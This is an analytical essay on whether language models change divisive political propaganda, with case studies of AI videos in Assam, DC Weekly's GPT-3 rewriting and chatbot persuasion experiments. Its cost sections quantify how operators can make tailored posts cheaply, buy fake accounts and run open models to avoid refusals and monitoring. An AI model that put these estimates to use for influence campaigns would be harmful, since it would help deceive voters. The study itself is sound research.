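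By contrast, *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020) covered more users over a longer period and found significant differences in their behaviour after IRA accounts had contacted them. But someone who is getting angrier about politics may attract both trolls and arguments, and would have changed without the contact. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* notes a similar problem with the null results, because the people who saw the Russian content were disproportionately those whose views could not shift much further.

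### Would the argument hold in a divided society?

Neither study took place in a society where one divide shapes most political competition, but the sceptics' argument may be stronger there. Each side usually has its own parties, newspapers and broadcasters, which supply grievances every day. Sinhalese politicians and monks in 1950s Ceylon needed no outside help to do the same. Anyone trying to spread a grievance in such a place today has to compete with professionals whom the audience already knows. Kapoor and Narayanan expect their analysis to fit best in close, polarised races where the main parties can reach voters equally well, because those voters already get all the misinformation they want.

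Where a divide is dormant, as between Chewas and Tumbukas in Zambia, sceptics can answer that a model would add supply without adding demand.

The argument is weakest for a group with a grievance but few outlets of its own. Before Spain's 2023 election, regional parties that got little space on television and in the press became particularly active online in the final weeks, which Democracy Reporting International interprets as a way to make up for thin coverage. Simon and Altay concede that AI-generated content could have more impact where few messages circulate, though they see no reason why it should have more impact than genuine content even there. They also cite research showing that group identity and social conflict make people more receptive to misinformation, so demand for it is probably higher in a divided society. They have no evidence on whether local politicians and newspapers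 already meet that demand. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that they rely mostly on research from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

### What the sceptics may be missing

Campaigners in the 2024 elections had weaker models than they have now. Better prose would not weaken the sceptics' case, since they never claimed that the prose was bad. Models that can run accounts, join groups and answer strangers are more of a problem for it, because those are ways of getting attention without buying it. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the idea of chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them as entirely speculative. Two years later Simon and Altay gave the idea its own section, arguing that people seldom change their politics to match even a romantic partner's, and that users would treat an AI companion with the same caution. This is reasonable, but the 2024 elections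 can't confirm it, since hardly anyone was running such a campaign then.

Small average effects can also decide a close vote. If advertising persuades 0.7 per cent of voters to switch, roughly the figure that Eady and colleagues cite from earlier experiments, it moves the margin by 1.4 points, nearly twice Trump's lead in Wisconsin. Sceptics reply that both sides advertise and the effects largely cancel out. This reply is weaker when only one side uses a new method, or when an outsider wants to inflame both sides and does not care who wins.

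The sceptics' argument may not hold for smaller-language groups, who may have been safe only because few outsiders could write to them. Bail and colleagues list linguistic and cultural barriers among the reasons to expect foreign persuaders to fail. If models lower those barriers, the weak results of 2016 are a poor guide, since the IRA was writing in English to an audience already well supplied with news. Four posts a day from Russian accounts made up about 3 per cent of the political posts in the average respondent's feed. For a reader whose language offers ten political posts a day, four more would make up 29 per cent. This example is hypothetical, and a bigger share of a feed is not the same as influence. But it shows how much the sceptics' case depends on the competition a message faces, which English-language studies cannot measure for readers of other languages.

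### More content, little more reach

If the sceptics are right, operators will produce many more messages, personas and translations but reach about as many people as before, so views per post should fall. Most of the audience should still be people who already agree, and most of the divisive messages that ordinary voters see should still come from politicians and established media.

The sceptics and the people who expect easy tailoring to matter both predict a flood of generated content, so settling the disagreement means measuring audiences rather than counting posts, particularly in smaller languages with few news outlets. The sceptics' view would be hard to defend if outsiders who could not write such a language used a model to reach a large audience of its speakers who did not already share the outsiders' views.

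## The view that the main users are domestic parties and movements

A third view holds that domestic parties, movements and friendly media will be the main users of AI in divisive politics, ahead of foreign agencies that pretend to be local. The reason is that a governing party already has an audience and people who trust it, and sceptics think a language model cannot supply either.

The Internet Research Agency's staff had to learn how Black activists write, whereas a party organiser grew up with the local grievance and knows which version of it wins votes. She can post under the party's own name, so she doesn't need an invented speaker, and a platform's search for hidden networks won't flag an official account. Posner's comparison of Zambia and Malawi supports this view, since the politicians who gain from using a cultural difference are normally the ones standing for election in that country.

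### Why rivals for one group's vote harden their positions

In *Politics in Plural Societies* (1972), Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle described what political scientists call ethnic outbidding. They assumed a society in which members of each group agree on ethnic questions, care about them intensely, and want the opposite of what the other group wants. Leaders of several groups may still govern together at first, often around independence, by staying vague about ethnic questions and talking about shared goals. But the coalition has more members than it needs, so some politicians see better prospects outside it. The easiest way for them to regain power is to campaign on the ethnic questions the coalition avoids. They accuse its leaders of selling out their own people, and the leaders must either take a harder line or lose votes. Rabushka and Shepsle expected the moderates to disappear and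 fair elections to end after that.

Donald Horowitz, in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), put more weight on the party system. In most countries, a party that becomes too extreme loses moderate voters to its opponent. If each group has its own parties and hardly anyone votes for another group's, a party has few such voters to lose. In 1950s Ceylon, a Sinhalese party that offended Tamils risked few votes, while one that seemed soft on them could lose votes to the other Sinhalese party. The quarrel over Bandaranaike's pact followed that pattern.

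Suppose an electorate has 60 voters in group X and 40 in group Y, and each has a preferred policy on school language, from 0 (only Y's language) to 10 (only X's). Y voters are spread evenly from 0 to 5 and X voters evenly from 5 to 10. Two parties competing for all 100 voters would both move towards the middle voter, at about 5.8. If Y voters have their own party and X voters never support it, two X parties compete for X voters alone and move towards the middle X voter, at 7.5, even though no voter's preference has changed.

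In this example, outbidding should stop at 7.5, because a party that moved on to 9 would lose to a rival at 7.5, which would be closer to most X voters. Parties would go further only if something else changed. If the mildest quarter of X voters stayed at home, for instance, the middle X voter would be at about 8.1. A campaign could also push X voters themselves towards 10, or persuade them that anyone who compromises is a traitor.

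Many scholars doubt that the spiral is inevitable. Kanchan Chandra used India as a counterexample in *Ethnic Parties and Democratic Stability* (2005). She argued that Indian institutions encourage people to identify by caste, language and tribe as well as religion, so a party that stirs up one divide runs into others. She also argued that an early round of outbidding there had given way to competition nearer the centre. In Northern Ireland, the Democratic Unionist Party and Sinn Féin overtook their more moderate rivals while softening their own policies. Paul Mitchell, Geoffrey Evans and Brendan O'Leary argued in 2009 that this happened because voters wanted the strongest defender of their group, which need not be the most extreme party.

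Cheaper content would change who can take part in this contest and how fast. A politician who wanted to accuse a bigger party of betrayal used to need a newspaper or a network of preachers. Now a small party can make the accusation in a video within hours, so the bigger party faces more rivals on its flank, though it can answer them just as quickly. A leader can also keep his own speeches within the law and leave the harsher version to supporters' accounts, which he can disown. All of this affects turnout and how much the issue matters to voters, which are what carry parties past 7.5, but it doesn't make X voters want a harder policy.

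### The Assam video

Assam, a state in northeast India, borders Bangladesh. Part of its older conflict was about language. The state made Assamese its official language in 1960, and in 1961 police in Silchar killed eleven people who were demanding recognition for Bengali. From 1979 Assamese nationalists campaigned against migrants from Bangladesh, and a 1985 settlement made 1971 the cut-off for deciding who was a foreigner.

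The political scientist Rahul Verma says in ThePrint's *Beef, borders & bigotry* (2025) that the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that governs both India and Assam, has "added a religious dimension" to this dispute. The journalist Nilanjan Mukhopadhyay traces the change to the late 1970s, when Balasaheb Deoras, who led the Hindu nationalist movement from which the BJP grew, began to describe Hindus who crossed the border as refugees and Muslims who did so as infiltrators. Defining outsiders by religion rather than language helps the BJP electorally, because it can then seek the votes of Bengali-speaking Hindus, who would otherwise count as outsiders.

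On 15 September 2025, a week before a local election in Assam's Bodoland region, the state BJP posted an AI-generated video on X about what Assam would be like without the BJP. Scroll's *SC issues notice on plea seeking removal of AI-generated video* gives its length as 36 seconds, and the fact-checking site Alt News gives it as 31. The video showed Muslims crowding public places and taking government land, and the leaders of the opposition Congress party in front of a Pakistani flag. It ended with a warning that the state would become 90 per cent Muslim, compared with about 34 per cent in the 2011 census.

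By early October the video had nearly 5 million views and 19,000 likes, according to the Alt News report, which The Wire republished. The account had a little over 200,000 followers. Some of those views must have come from critics sharing the video, and X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen. Even so, the party reached a large audience, which sceptics describe as the bottleneck, without buying an advertisement or inventing a persona. It also didn't need to fool anyone, since viewers could see that the video showed an imagined future.

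The video was one of many such posts. Alt News examined 100 posts the account published between 1 and 12 September and classed nearly 40 as communal, the Indian term for content that sets religious communities against each other. Those posts often drew the most views. BJP leaders replied that the video was about illegal immigration. Pijush Hazarika, a state leader, asked whether critics who called it Islamophobic were assuming that all Muslims were illegal immigrants. Alt News answered that the account had used Muslim dress and slurs against Muslims to mock its opponents' supporters in general, which makes the defence hard to accept.

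This was strictly a wedge rather than outbidding, because the Congress draws support from both communities and no rival Hindu party was offering a harder line than the BJP's. Verma described the strategy as linking the opposition to migrants and Muslims in voters' minds, which would give the opposition's Hindu supporters a reason to leave it. The BJP had used outbidding earlier, against Asom Gana Parishad, a regional party that grew out of the campaign of 1979 and once led the politics of migration in Assam. The BJP took up that party's cause in a harder, religious form, and Asom Gana Parishad is now its junior ally.

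### Seven months in court

The Congress complained to police in the state capital, alleging among other things that the BJP had promoted enmity between religious groups. The journalist Qurban Ali and the former judge Anjana Prakash asked the Supreme Court to have the video removed. They did so in an older hate speech case, in which the court had ordered police to register cases without waiting for a complaint.

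On 7 October 2025 Justices Vikram Nath and Sandeep Mehta issued a notice, which requires the other side to respond but decides nothing. By 9 October the post was gone. The court had planned a hearing for 28 October, but Central Chronicle's *SC to hear plea on Nov 25* reported that it had still not taken up the matter by the end of the month. The judges finished hearing the whole batch of hate speech petitions in January 2026 and ruled on 29 April, 20 days after Assam had voted.

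LiveLaw's *No Legislative Vacuum On Hate Speech* (2026) describes the application about the Assam video as the latest in that batch. In the judgment, *Ashwini Kumar Upadhyay versus Union of India & Ors* (2026), Nath wrote that existing criminal law covers hate speech, that the failures were mostly in enforcement, and that judges cannot create new offences. The court dismissed the petitions and disposed of all pending applications, and its final directions do not mention the video.

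On 7 February 2026 the party's official account shared a video of the chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, firing a rifle at an image of two visibly Muslim men. The video came down after an outcry, and the party removed one of its social media organisers, News Arena India reported. The Communist Party of India (Marxist) and others petitioned the Supreme Court, which sent them to the state's High Court on 16 February. Saxena's *SC Declines To Hear Pleas Against Assam CM Over Rifle Video* (2026) quotes the chief justice complaining that his court turns into "a political battleground" before every election.

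The Gauhati High Court asked Sarma to respond on 26 February but declined to restrain him in the meantime, according to NewsDrum. At the end of May, after he had won the election, he answered in an affidavit that the accusations relied on isolated lines from press clippings, which could distort his meaning, as Upadhyay reported in *Selective Parts From Interviews Can Distort True Meaning* (2026).

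The case illustrates a difficulty with a governing party that has no parallel with a foreign agency. In India police have the duty to open hate speech cases, and a state's police answer to its government. (Which legal remedies can work in general is a separate question.)

### The 2026 election

The BJP won 82 of Assam's 126 seats, according to the Election Commission of India's *General Election to Assembly Constituencies* (2026). Rediff's *BJP-led NDA scores hat-trick in Assam, bags 102 seats* (2026) reported that this was the party's first majority there without its allies, who won another 20 seats. The Congress fell to 19 seats. Gaurav Gogoi, its leader in the state and the target of many AI videos, lost his constituency by 23,182 votes. During the count, Open's *BJP Tightens Grip on Northeast* reported that 18 of the 19 Congress candidates then leading were Muslim.

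A wedge campaign aims to leave a party with seats on only one side of the religious divide, but such a result is not evidence that AI videos caused it. The BJP had governed for ten years, and Sarma had used the same themes in speeches long before the videos appeared. Constituency boundaries had also changed, in a way that critics say reduced Muslim representation. Seats are also a crude measure of votes, because in a first-past-the-post system a modest shift in votes can take a party from a bare majority to a landslide.

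The most detailed count of AI content in the campaign comes from Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy, a foundation in the Netherlands, and BOOM (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, reported its findings. The foundation examined more than 2,400 posts from November 2025 to early April 2026 and rated 432 on Facebook and Instagram as likely or very likely AI-generated. Those 432 posts drew 45 million views, and 40.2 million of them went to 102 posts from a single Instagram account, Politooons. Its posts averaged almost 400,000 views each, compared with about 16,000 for the rest. The reach of the Russian posts of 2016 was similarly concentrated in a very small part of the operation.

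BOOM reports just over 100,000 likes in total for the 432 posts but 4.57 million for Politooons alone, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or they must cover different posts. Another count by the same foundation, which The Quint reported, found just over 150 AI-generated posts among 8,635 in three months, with about 1.4 million views. AI content therefore made up about 18 per cent of the first sample and 2 per cent of the second, and neither figure is a reliable estimate of its share of the whole campaign.

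The foundation's findings also suggest that domestic actors do not always work in the open. The BJP's and Sarma's official pages supplied speeches and themes, which supporters' pages repackaged. But many of the accounts producing the most AI content named no owner and disclosed no link to a party. One used AI-generated young Assamese women who spoke to the camera in Assamese or Hindi and mixed cultural pride with political hints. The Russian agency used similar invented personas, but the people behind this account probably knew the audience well. The account drew 161,000 views, a tiny fraction of the number for Politooons, which used cartoons and did not pose as a local person.

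The foundation says these narratives feed into government action, in what it calls a propaganda-to-policy pipeline that ends in evictions and changes to the voter roll. The narratives and government action did coincide in Assam, where Alt News reported that the state demolished the homes of over 3,000 Bengali Muslims from June 2025. But government action there fed the narratives at least as much as the reverse. Citizenship tribunals and campaigns against migrants are decades older than image generators, and posts celebrating evictions could only come after them. The evidence better supports the claim that a governing party can advertise what it is already doing to a group, which gives its threats a weight that no foreign account could match.

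### How much of the hatred is generated?

The Assam videos are part of a wider pattern. *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India*, by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, documents 1,326 AI-generated images and videos hostile to Muslims that 297 accounts posted in Hindi and English between May 2023 and May 2025. The researchers checked every post by hand.

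The researchers deliberately chose extremist right-wing accounts with many followers, high engagement and a consistent record of hateful posts. The sample can therefore show what such accounts do with AI but not how common the material is in India.

| Platform | Accounts | Posts | Views counted | Likes, comments and shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 146 | 509 | 24.1 million | 0.8 million |
| Instagram | 92 | 462 | about 0.4 million | 1.9 million |
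| Facebook | 59 | 355 | almost none | 0.1 million |

The headline figure of 27.3 million engagements includes 24.5 million views, almost all from X. Likes, comments and shares total about 2.8 million, and by that measure Instagram leads with roughly 4,000 per post to X's 1,500. The researchers also credit sexualised images of Muslim women with 6.7 million "interactions", the most of any category. That number must include views, since it is higher than the total of likes, comments and shares in the whole study.

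Few such posts appeared before mid-2024. The number then rose sharply, peaking in September 2024 and March 2025. The researchers attribute the rise to image tools becoming easier to use, which is plausible, but they counted only AI-generated posts. The same accounts may already have been posting just as much hatred in photographs, drawings and text, in which case AI replaced older material instead of adding to it.

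The researchers reported 187 of the posts to the platforms for breaking their rules, and one of them, on X, had come down by the time of publication. Large accounts could evidently post openly and break the rules with little risk of moderation. Hindu nationalist news outlets also made and spread such images, giving the images an established readership that a network of fake accounts would have had to build.

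One comparison, by the investigative group Bellingcat, does include posts made without AI. It covered BJP posts in Assam and neighbouring West Bengal from December 2025, when both states were preparing to vote. According to an automated summary of the investigation, AllMind AI's *How India's Ruling Party is Using AI to Boost Hate Speech*, 194 of 499 posts met the United Nations definition of hate speech, and 31 of those 194 contained obvious AI imagery. If the summary is accurate, about five in six of the hateful posts had no obvious AI imagery. Opposition parties also used AI images, but the summary reports none that Bellingcat judged hateful.

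All this evidence concerns images and video, so it applies to language models only by analogy. The analogy is good for cost and speed, as one person can now produce in an afternoon what used to take a studio. It is worse for language, because a picture of a crowd at the border works on viewers who speak Assamese, Bengali or Hindi, and on those who can't read, whereas a text has to be written well in each language. Images also stir feeling at a glance, and a paragraph from a model may not. Researchers have begun to test whether such material hardens opinion at all, with a survey experiment on religious misinformation in India.

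### Leaders who speak every language

Language models play a more direct part in Indian politics through translation. India has 22 official languages and hundreds of others. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi, campaigns mainly in Hindi, which many voters in the south and east understand poorly or resent. Shukla and Schneier recount in *AI's 'positive role' during Indian polls amidst deepfakes disinformation* that Modi asked a crowd celebrating the ties between Tamil Nadu and the northern city of Varanasi to put on earphones, and an AI system called Bhashini translated his Hindi into Tamil as he spoke. Since 2022, his party's app has offered his speeches with voiceovers in eight languages, including Tamil and Bengali. Tech Policy Press describes Bhashini as a government creation, so a state service was also translating for a party leader.

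Modi told his listeners that a machine was translating, but campaigns have not always been so open. BOOM reported that in the 2025 state election in Bihar, politicians appeared to speak in dialects they had never recorded, and voters had no way of knowing. Disclosure matters because a cloned voice with the right accent does more than convey a politician's message, as an interpreter would. It also implies that he belongs to the listeners' community.

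In April 2026, with five state-level elections under way or approaching, parties in Tamil Nadu were using AI-generated songs and deepfake videos to attract young, first-time voters, according to Khaleej Times' *Use of AI, deepfakes, holograms to woo voters raises concerns* (2026). India had required labels on AI content since February, but The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026) found at least 19 unlabelled AI visuals from that season's campaigns. That is a small number for five elections, though reporters could only count the visuals they recognised as AI-generated.

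Hindi would be an obvious subject for divisive AI content. Tamil parties have fought its official status since before independence, and in 2025 Maharashtra's government withdrew an order on teaching Hindi in primary schools after two parties that compete for Marathi speakers announced a joint protest march. Yet none of these counts of AI content reports a campaign that used it to inflame the dispute over Hindi. This is weak evidence that no such campaign took place, because the researchers were looking for hostility to Muslims or for deepfakes of politicians. Parties may also have little use for AI content when they already have a current grievance and a good speaker.

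Shukla and Schneier, who write about technology and democracy, draw a hopeful conclusion from the 2024 general election. They report an estimate that parties spent 50 million dollars on authorised AI content, and judge that campaigns used it mainly to connect with voters, including rural and poor people whom politicians seldom address in their own language. Where AI did carry violent rhetoric against Muslims, they attribute the harm to the rhetoric rather than the tool. The invented election, in which party B wanted X voters to hear about schools and Y voters to hear about something else, provides a further argument for their view. Cheap translation helps B write both messages, but it also helps Y voters, journalists and rivals find out what B said to X.

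Their article does not measure whether any Tamil listener felt closer to Hindi speakers after hearing Modi in Tamil. His party, the BJP, won none of Tamil Nadu's seats in the national parliament that year. A tool that translates a friendly speech into eight languages will do the same for a hostile one. A party's choice between the two depends on whose votes it wants, as Horowitz's account of party competition would predict. The BJP cannot win in Tamil Nadu without Tamil speakers, so it spends money on making itself understood to them. In Assam, by contrast, ThePrint reports that Sarma has said the party does not need the votes of the Bengali-speaking Muslims of the river islands for the next ten years.

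## What a tailored message costs to produce

People mostly agree, whether or not they fear AI tailoring, that a language model can produce another version of a message cheaply. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, tried to estimate how cheaply. He compared a propagandist who pays people to write short social media posts with one who pays people to check a model's drafts.

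### Writing against checking

If a writer earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour, each post costs w/L. Musser took both numbers from press reports about Russian operations. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) advertised jobs in 2014 and 2015 at the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour, and its Twitter staff reportedly had to write five or six tweets an hour. In 2022, Cyber Front Z, an apparently related operation, offered a job to a reporter from the St Petersburg outlet Fontanka. It paid $1.41 to $2.78 an hour and required 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. Musser treated every wage and every pace between the extremes as equally likely and sampled combinations at random. The estimated cost per post ranged from $0.06 to $1.91 and averaged $0.44.

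For the team, let a be how many times faster a person can prompt for and check a draft than write a post. Let IC be the cost of running the model for one draft, and p the share of drafts fit to post, perhaps after a light edit. Each draft then costs w/(aL) + IC, and the team needs 1/p drafts for every post it publishes. It is cheaper than the writers when

(w/(aL) + IC)/p < w/L

Suppose a person can check a draft five times as fast as they can write a post (a = 5), and the model costs $0.01 per draft (IC = $0.01). A post written by hand costs $0.44, so checking a draft costs $0.44/5 = $0.088, and generating it brings the total to $0.098. If half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs $0.196, less than half the cost of writing one by hand. At Musser's average wage of $5.47 an hour, $0.44 buys nearly five minutes of writing and $0.088 buys just under a minute of checking. The model stops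 saving money when p, the share of drafts that are usable, falls below 0.098/0.44, or about 0.22, because the reviewer then spends too much time on drafts that get thrown away.

Musser estimated that, on average across his samples, a model saves money once about 25 per cent of its drafts are usable (95 per cent interval, 12 to 51 per cent). If 75 per cent are usable, he estimated, it would cut the cost of writing ten million posts by about two-thirds, or some $3 million. He estimated that a highly reliable model could save at most about 70 per cent. A saving of $3 million would matter a good deal to a small firm that sells influence, but it is less than a third of what the Internet Research Agency reportedly budgeted for 2014 alone.

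Since the model costs so little to run, the condition comes down to roughly p > 1/a, and wages almost cancel out. Russian pay rates therefore affect how much an operator saves but hardly affect whether the team is cheaper than the writers, so the threshold should hold roughly in countries with quite different wages. The weak point is Musser's assumed range for a, 2 to 10, which he took mostly from studies of programmers using coding assistants. Checking whether a post sounds like a Flemish pensioner is a different task, and nobody seems to have timed it. For p, he could point to Goldstein and colleagues' propaganda experiment, in which 16 of 18 articles by GPT-3 made the intended point, a usable share of 89 per cent, though that is a low standard for usable.

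### Three groups, two languages

The following estimates apply Musser's formula to tailoring, which he did not do himself. An operator who wants 1,000 posts for each of three groups in each of two languages needs 6,000 posts. They would cost $2,640 to write by hand and $1,176 to produce with the team in the example.

Musser assumed a post of 40 tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. Model prices have changed since 2023, when GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for one of the strongest models now on sale. OpenAI charges $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest model of that generation. The table adds a 500-token prompt to each draft and keeps a at 5 and p at 0.5.

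| How the operator makes the posts | Cost per post | Cost of 6,000 | Usable share needed to beat writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write them | $0.44 | $2,640 | |
| Team, IC = $0.01 | $0.20 | $1,176 | 0.22 |
| Team, Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.19 | $1,123 | 0.21 |
| Team, GPT-6 Luna | $0.18 | $1,057 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna, nobody checks | $0.00007 | $0.42 | |

Even a free model would leave a bill of $1,056, all of it the reviewer's pay. Better drafts would help more than cheaper ones. If nine drafts in ten were usable instead of five, the Luna team's bill would drop to about $590. (Prices could also work the other way: 500 tokens of reasoning before each draft would add two cents with Fable 5.2, more than the whole IC in Musser's example.)

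Longer texts also cost little to generate. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, had seven models write misleading articles and measured an average cost of 0.13 to 4.34 US cents each, depending on the model. They counted only the articles that the models agreed to write, and in Musser's formula a refusal lowers p. An operator can avoid refusals and monitoring by running an open model. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, simulated the computing needs of past disinformation campaigns, among others, and found that nearly all could run on consumer hardware. He acknowledges that models of that size may not yet be good enough for such campaigns.

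Paying people to write one post in each of the 120 versions from the invented election would cost about $53 at Russian wages, too little to have deterred anyone from tailoring messages. But the formula uses the same price for every writer, so it leaves out the difficulty of finding people who can pass as members of each group.

### Somebody has to read the language

Half of the 6,000 posts are in the second language, and someone has to read about 6,000 drafts to get those 3,000 posts. At Musser's average pace, that takes roughly 100 hours, compared with some 240 hours to write the posts from scratch. The model cuts the work by about 60 per cent, but the operator still has to find a person who reads the language well and knows what its speakers would find odd.

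An operator without such a person can have a model translate the drafts back, which shows what they mean but not how they sound to a native speaker, or can post them unchecked. In the example, posting unchecked cuts the cost of the second language from about $530 with Luna to 21 cents, but a competent reader would have rejected 1,500 of the 3,000 posts. The operator saves the most in the language where they can't see the mistakes, and p is probably lower there if the language is a smaller one, because models write smaller languages less well.

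Live conversations go without human review because no one can check every reply before it goes out. *Tailored Truths* (2025) compares the cost of a 15-minute debate with a personalising model to the reported pay of trafficking victims whom scam operators in Myanmar force to chat with targets. The victims get the equivalent of $2.13 an hour, or about 53 cents for 15 minutes. The model was 119 times more cost-effective, which implies a cost of less than half a cent. But if the model makes a mistake in a smaller language, the person it is trying to persuade will see it.

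Domestic parties in bilingual regions save money on checking posts, because they have members who read both languages and will do this work for free. A model does most of the writing, and volunteers can check the posts on their phones.

### Costs outside the formula

Musser estimated only the cost of producing content. He left out the costs of finding the right channels, getting posts in front of people, and maintaining false accounts, and he notes that an operation may spend more on the accounts than on writing.

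Vendors sell a way past the text-message check that platforms require of new users. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that over the year to July 2025 the average price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. The world average was $0.10 for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp. One large vendor's phone numbers worked for American Facebook accounts only 21 per cent of the time, and another's worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

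If the platform removes each account after ten posts, the 6,000 posts need 600 accounts. These add $60 at X's average price and $612 at WhatsApp's, whether people or models write the posts. With WhatsApp accounts, the team's saving falls from 55 to 45 per cent of the total. At the Japanese average price, the accounts cost $2,958, more than writing every post by hand, and the saving falls to 26 per cent.

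WhatsApp and Telegram show a user's phone number, so a fake persona there needs a local one. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 15 per cent on WhatsApp and 12 per cent on Telegram. Cambridge researchers suspect that influence operations drove up demand. They found no link between elections and prices on Facebook, where an account from one country can pass unnoticed in another.

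Distribution is harder to price. About ten euros buys 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments, according to earlier research the university cites, but fake views don't change anyone's mind. Real attention costs much more, as the Yale experiments below show. Local knowledge has no list price. An operator needs someone who knows which grievance is current, which town it concerns and how the other side will reply, and pays for that knowledge once per divide, not once per post.

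The IRA's staffing gives a rough idea of the overhead. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a team of 400 published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the height of the 2016 campaign. Musser's slowest writer would finish one person's weekly share, two and a half pieces, in half an hour. The staff and output figures can't describe the same work, and the weekly count must leave out a great deal, since the agency's Twitter accounts alone posted millions of tweets. Still, most of the staff's time probably went on something other than writing for American audiences.

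Musser did not count improvements in quality, such as fewer copied sentences and mistranslated idioms, which would make a model worth using even if it saved no money. He also warns that propaganda offices may not behave like firms. For example, a department whose budget depends on its headcount has little reason to replace its writers.

### A Russian-linked site before and after

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the same operation before and after it adopted a language model. DC Weekly posed as an American news site and belonged to a Russian-linked network that spread false stories about Ukraine. Until 20 September 2023 it copied articles word for word from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, changing little more than the name of the source. From that date it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media, with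 a slant the operators specified. The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's busier months before the switch. Wack and colleagues used those months for a fairer comparison because the site had slowed down in the last two. The range of topics also widened. Average entropy, which is higher when an article's content spreads more evenly over different topics, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Articles about guns and crime became more common, even after allowing for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

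They then asked 880 Americans to read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets moved readers towards the articles' arguments. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

DC Weekly published more after adopting GPT-3, with no measurable loss of persuasiveness, as one would expect from Musser's argument, but the site doesn't test his formula well. Its staff had been copying articles, which is quicker than writing them, so GPT-3 can't have saved much in writers' wages. It gave them text that search engines wouldn't match to an original, a consistent slant, and English versions of Russian stories. Wack and colleagues don't know what either method cost and can't rule out that something else in the operation changed at the same time.

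The operators also skipped much of the checking. Some articles went out with the model's own notes about the tone it had adopted, and one stated that GPT-3 had generated it. This hardly mattered for most of the site's articles, which were there to make DC Weekly look like a newspaper. The stories that mattered most were a dozen or so fabrications about Ukrainian corruption, which Wack and colleagues describe as carefully crafted. One of them, about yachts that President Zelenskyy had supposedly bought, reached tens of thousands of social media users, and some members of Congress repeated it. A wedge message in the voice of a community member has to be crafted as carefully as those stories, so DC Weekly's savings may not carry over to it.

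A campaign that OpenAI reported in August 2026 also combined generated and copied text. Its operators, very likely in Russia, prompted ChatGPT in Russian to write comments, mostly in English, and told it to hide any sign of their own language. The articles on the website they were promoting did not come from OpenAI's models. Many were copies of real academic work, and copying is still cheaper than generating text when readers are unlikely to look it up.

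Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed people on both sides of the problem in Taiwan and India for *Generative Propaganda* (2025). They concluded that the focus on deceptive deepfakes draws attention away from wider uses of AI to persuade and distort. Efficiency was also a main theme in the interviews.

### The price of a changed mind

A post that costs 20 cents to make may persuade nobody. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated the full cost of changing a voter's view, including the cost of getting the voter's attention. The researchers first ran experiments with 10,417 Americans, who talked to a chatbot, watched a persuasive video or saw something unrelated. The chatbot and the video each immediately raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents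 by about 13 percentage points. About five weeks later, support was still about 5 points higher.

Chen and colleagues then estimated what the two methods would cost outside the laboratory. For video, they asked 12 experts how much of a laboratory effect would survive in real YouTube advertising. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent. They used the lowest, because real campaigns often have tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. One per cent of a 5-point effect is 0.05 points, or one viewer in 2,000. At 5 cents a view, that is $100 per person persuaded.

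Researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. Starting 55 conversations cost $199.74, or $3.63 each, and running the model added 5 cents per conversation. If one conversation in 20 changes a mind for good, each lasting change costs $74. Paying people a dollar to take part lowered that to $53, and recruiting through the survey company Prolific lowered it to $48. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives a range of $48 to $75 for the version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*.

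Chen and colleagues admit that their comparison is lopsided, because it assumes that video keeps 1 per cent of its laboratory effect and a chatbot keeps all of it. If video kept 14 per cent, the experts' median estimate, it would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than any of the chatbot figures. There is a case for treating the two differently, since someone who chooses to argue with a chatbot is paying attention and someone waiting for a YouTube video to start may not be. But a chatbot whose users are recruited through Prolific matches video's $100 only if it keeps at least 48 per cent of its effect, and one advertised on Meta to unpaid users must keep at least 74 per cent. The finding that chatbots are cheaper therefore depends on an untested assumption about how much of these effects remains outside the laboratory.

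Newer models are a reason to lower the chatbot cost estimates. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested models from 2025 on the same immigration question and found an average immediate effect of 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. They did not measure whether that advantage lasted for weeks, but if it did, the price would drop by about a third, to between $32 and $49.

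Scale is the other limit. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading one in 20 of them would mean 5,500 people. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, reaching 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. YouTube estimated that a month-long video campaign would reach 42 million viewers, which would persuade 21,000. The two methods would persuade almost the same share of the people they reach, but advertisers buy millions of video views every day, and no one has tried to start a million political conversations through advertisements.

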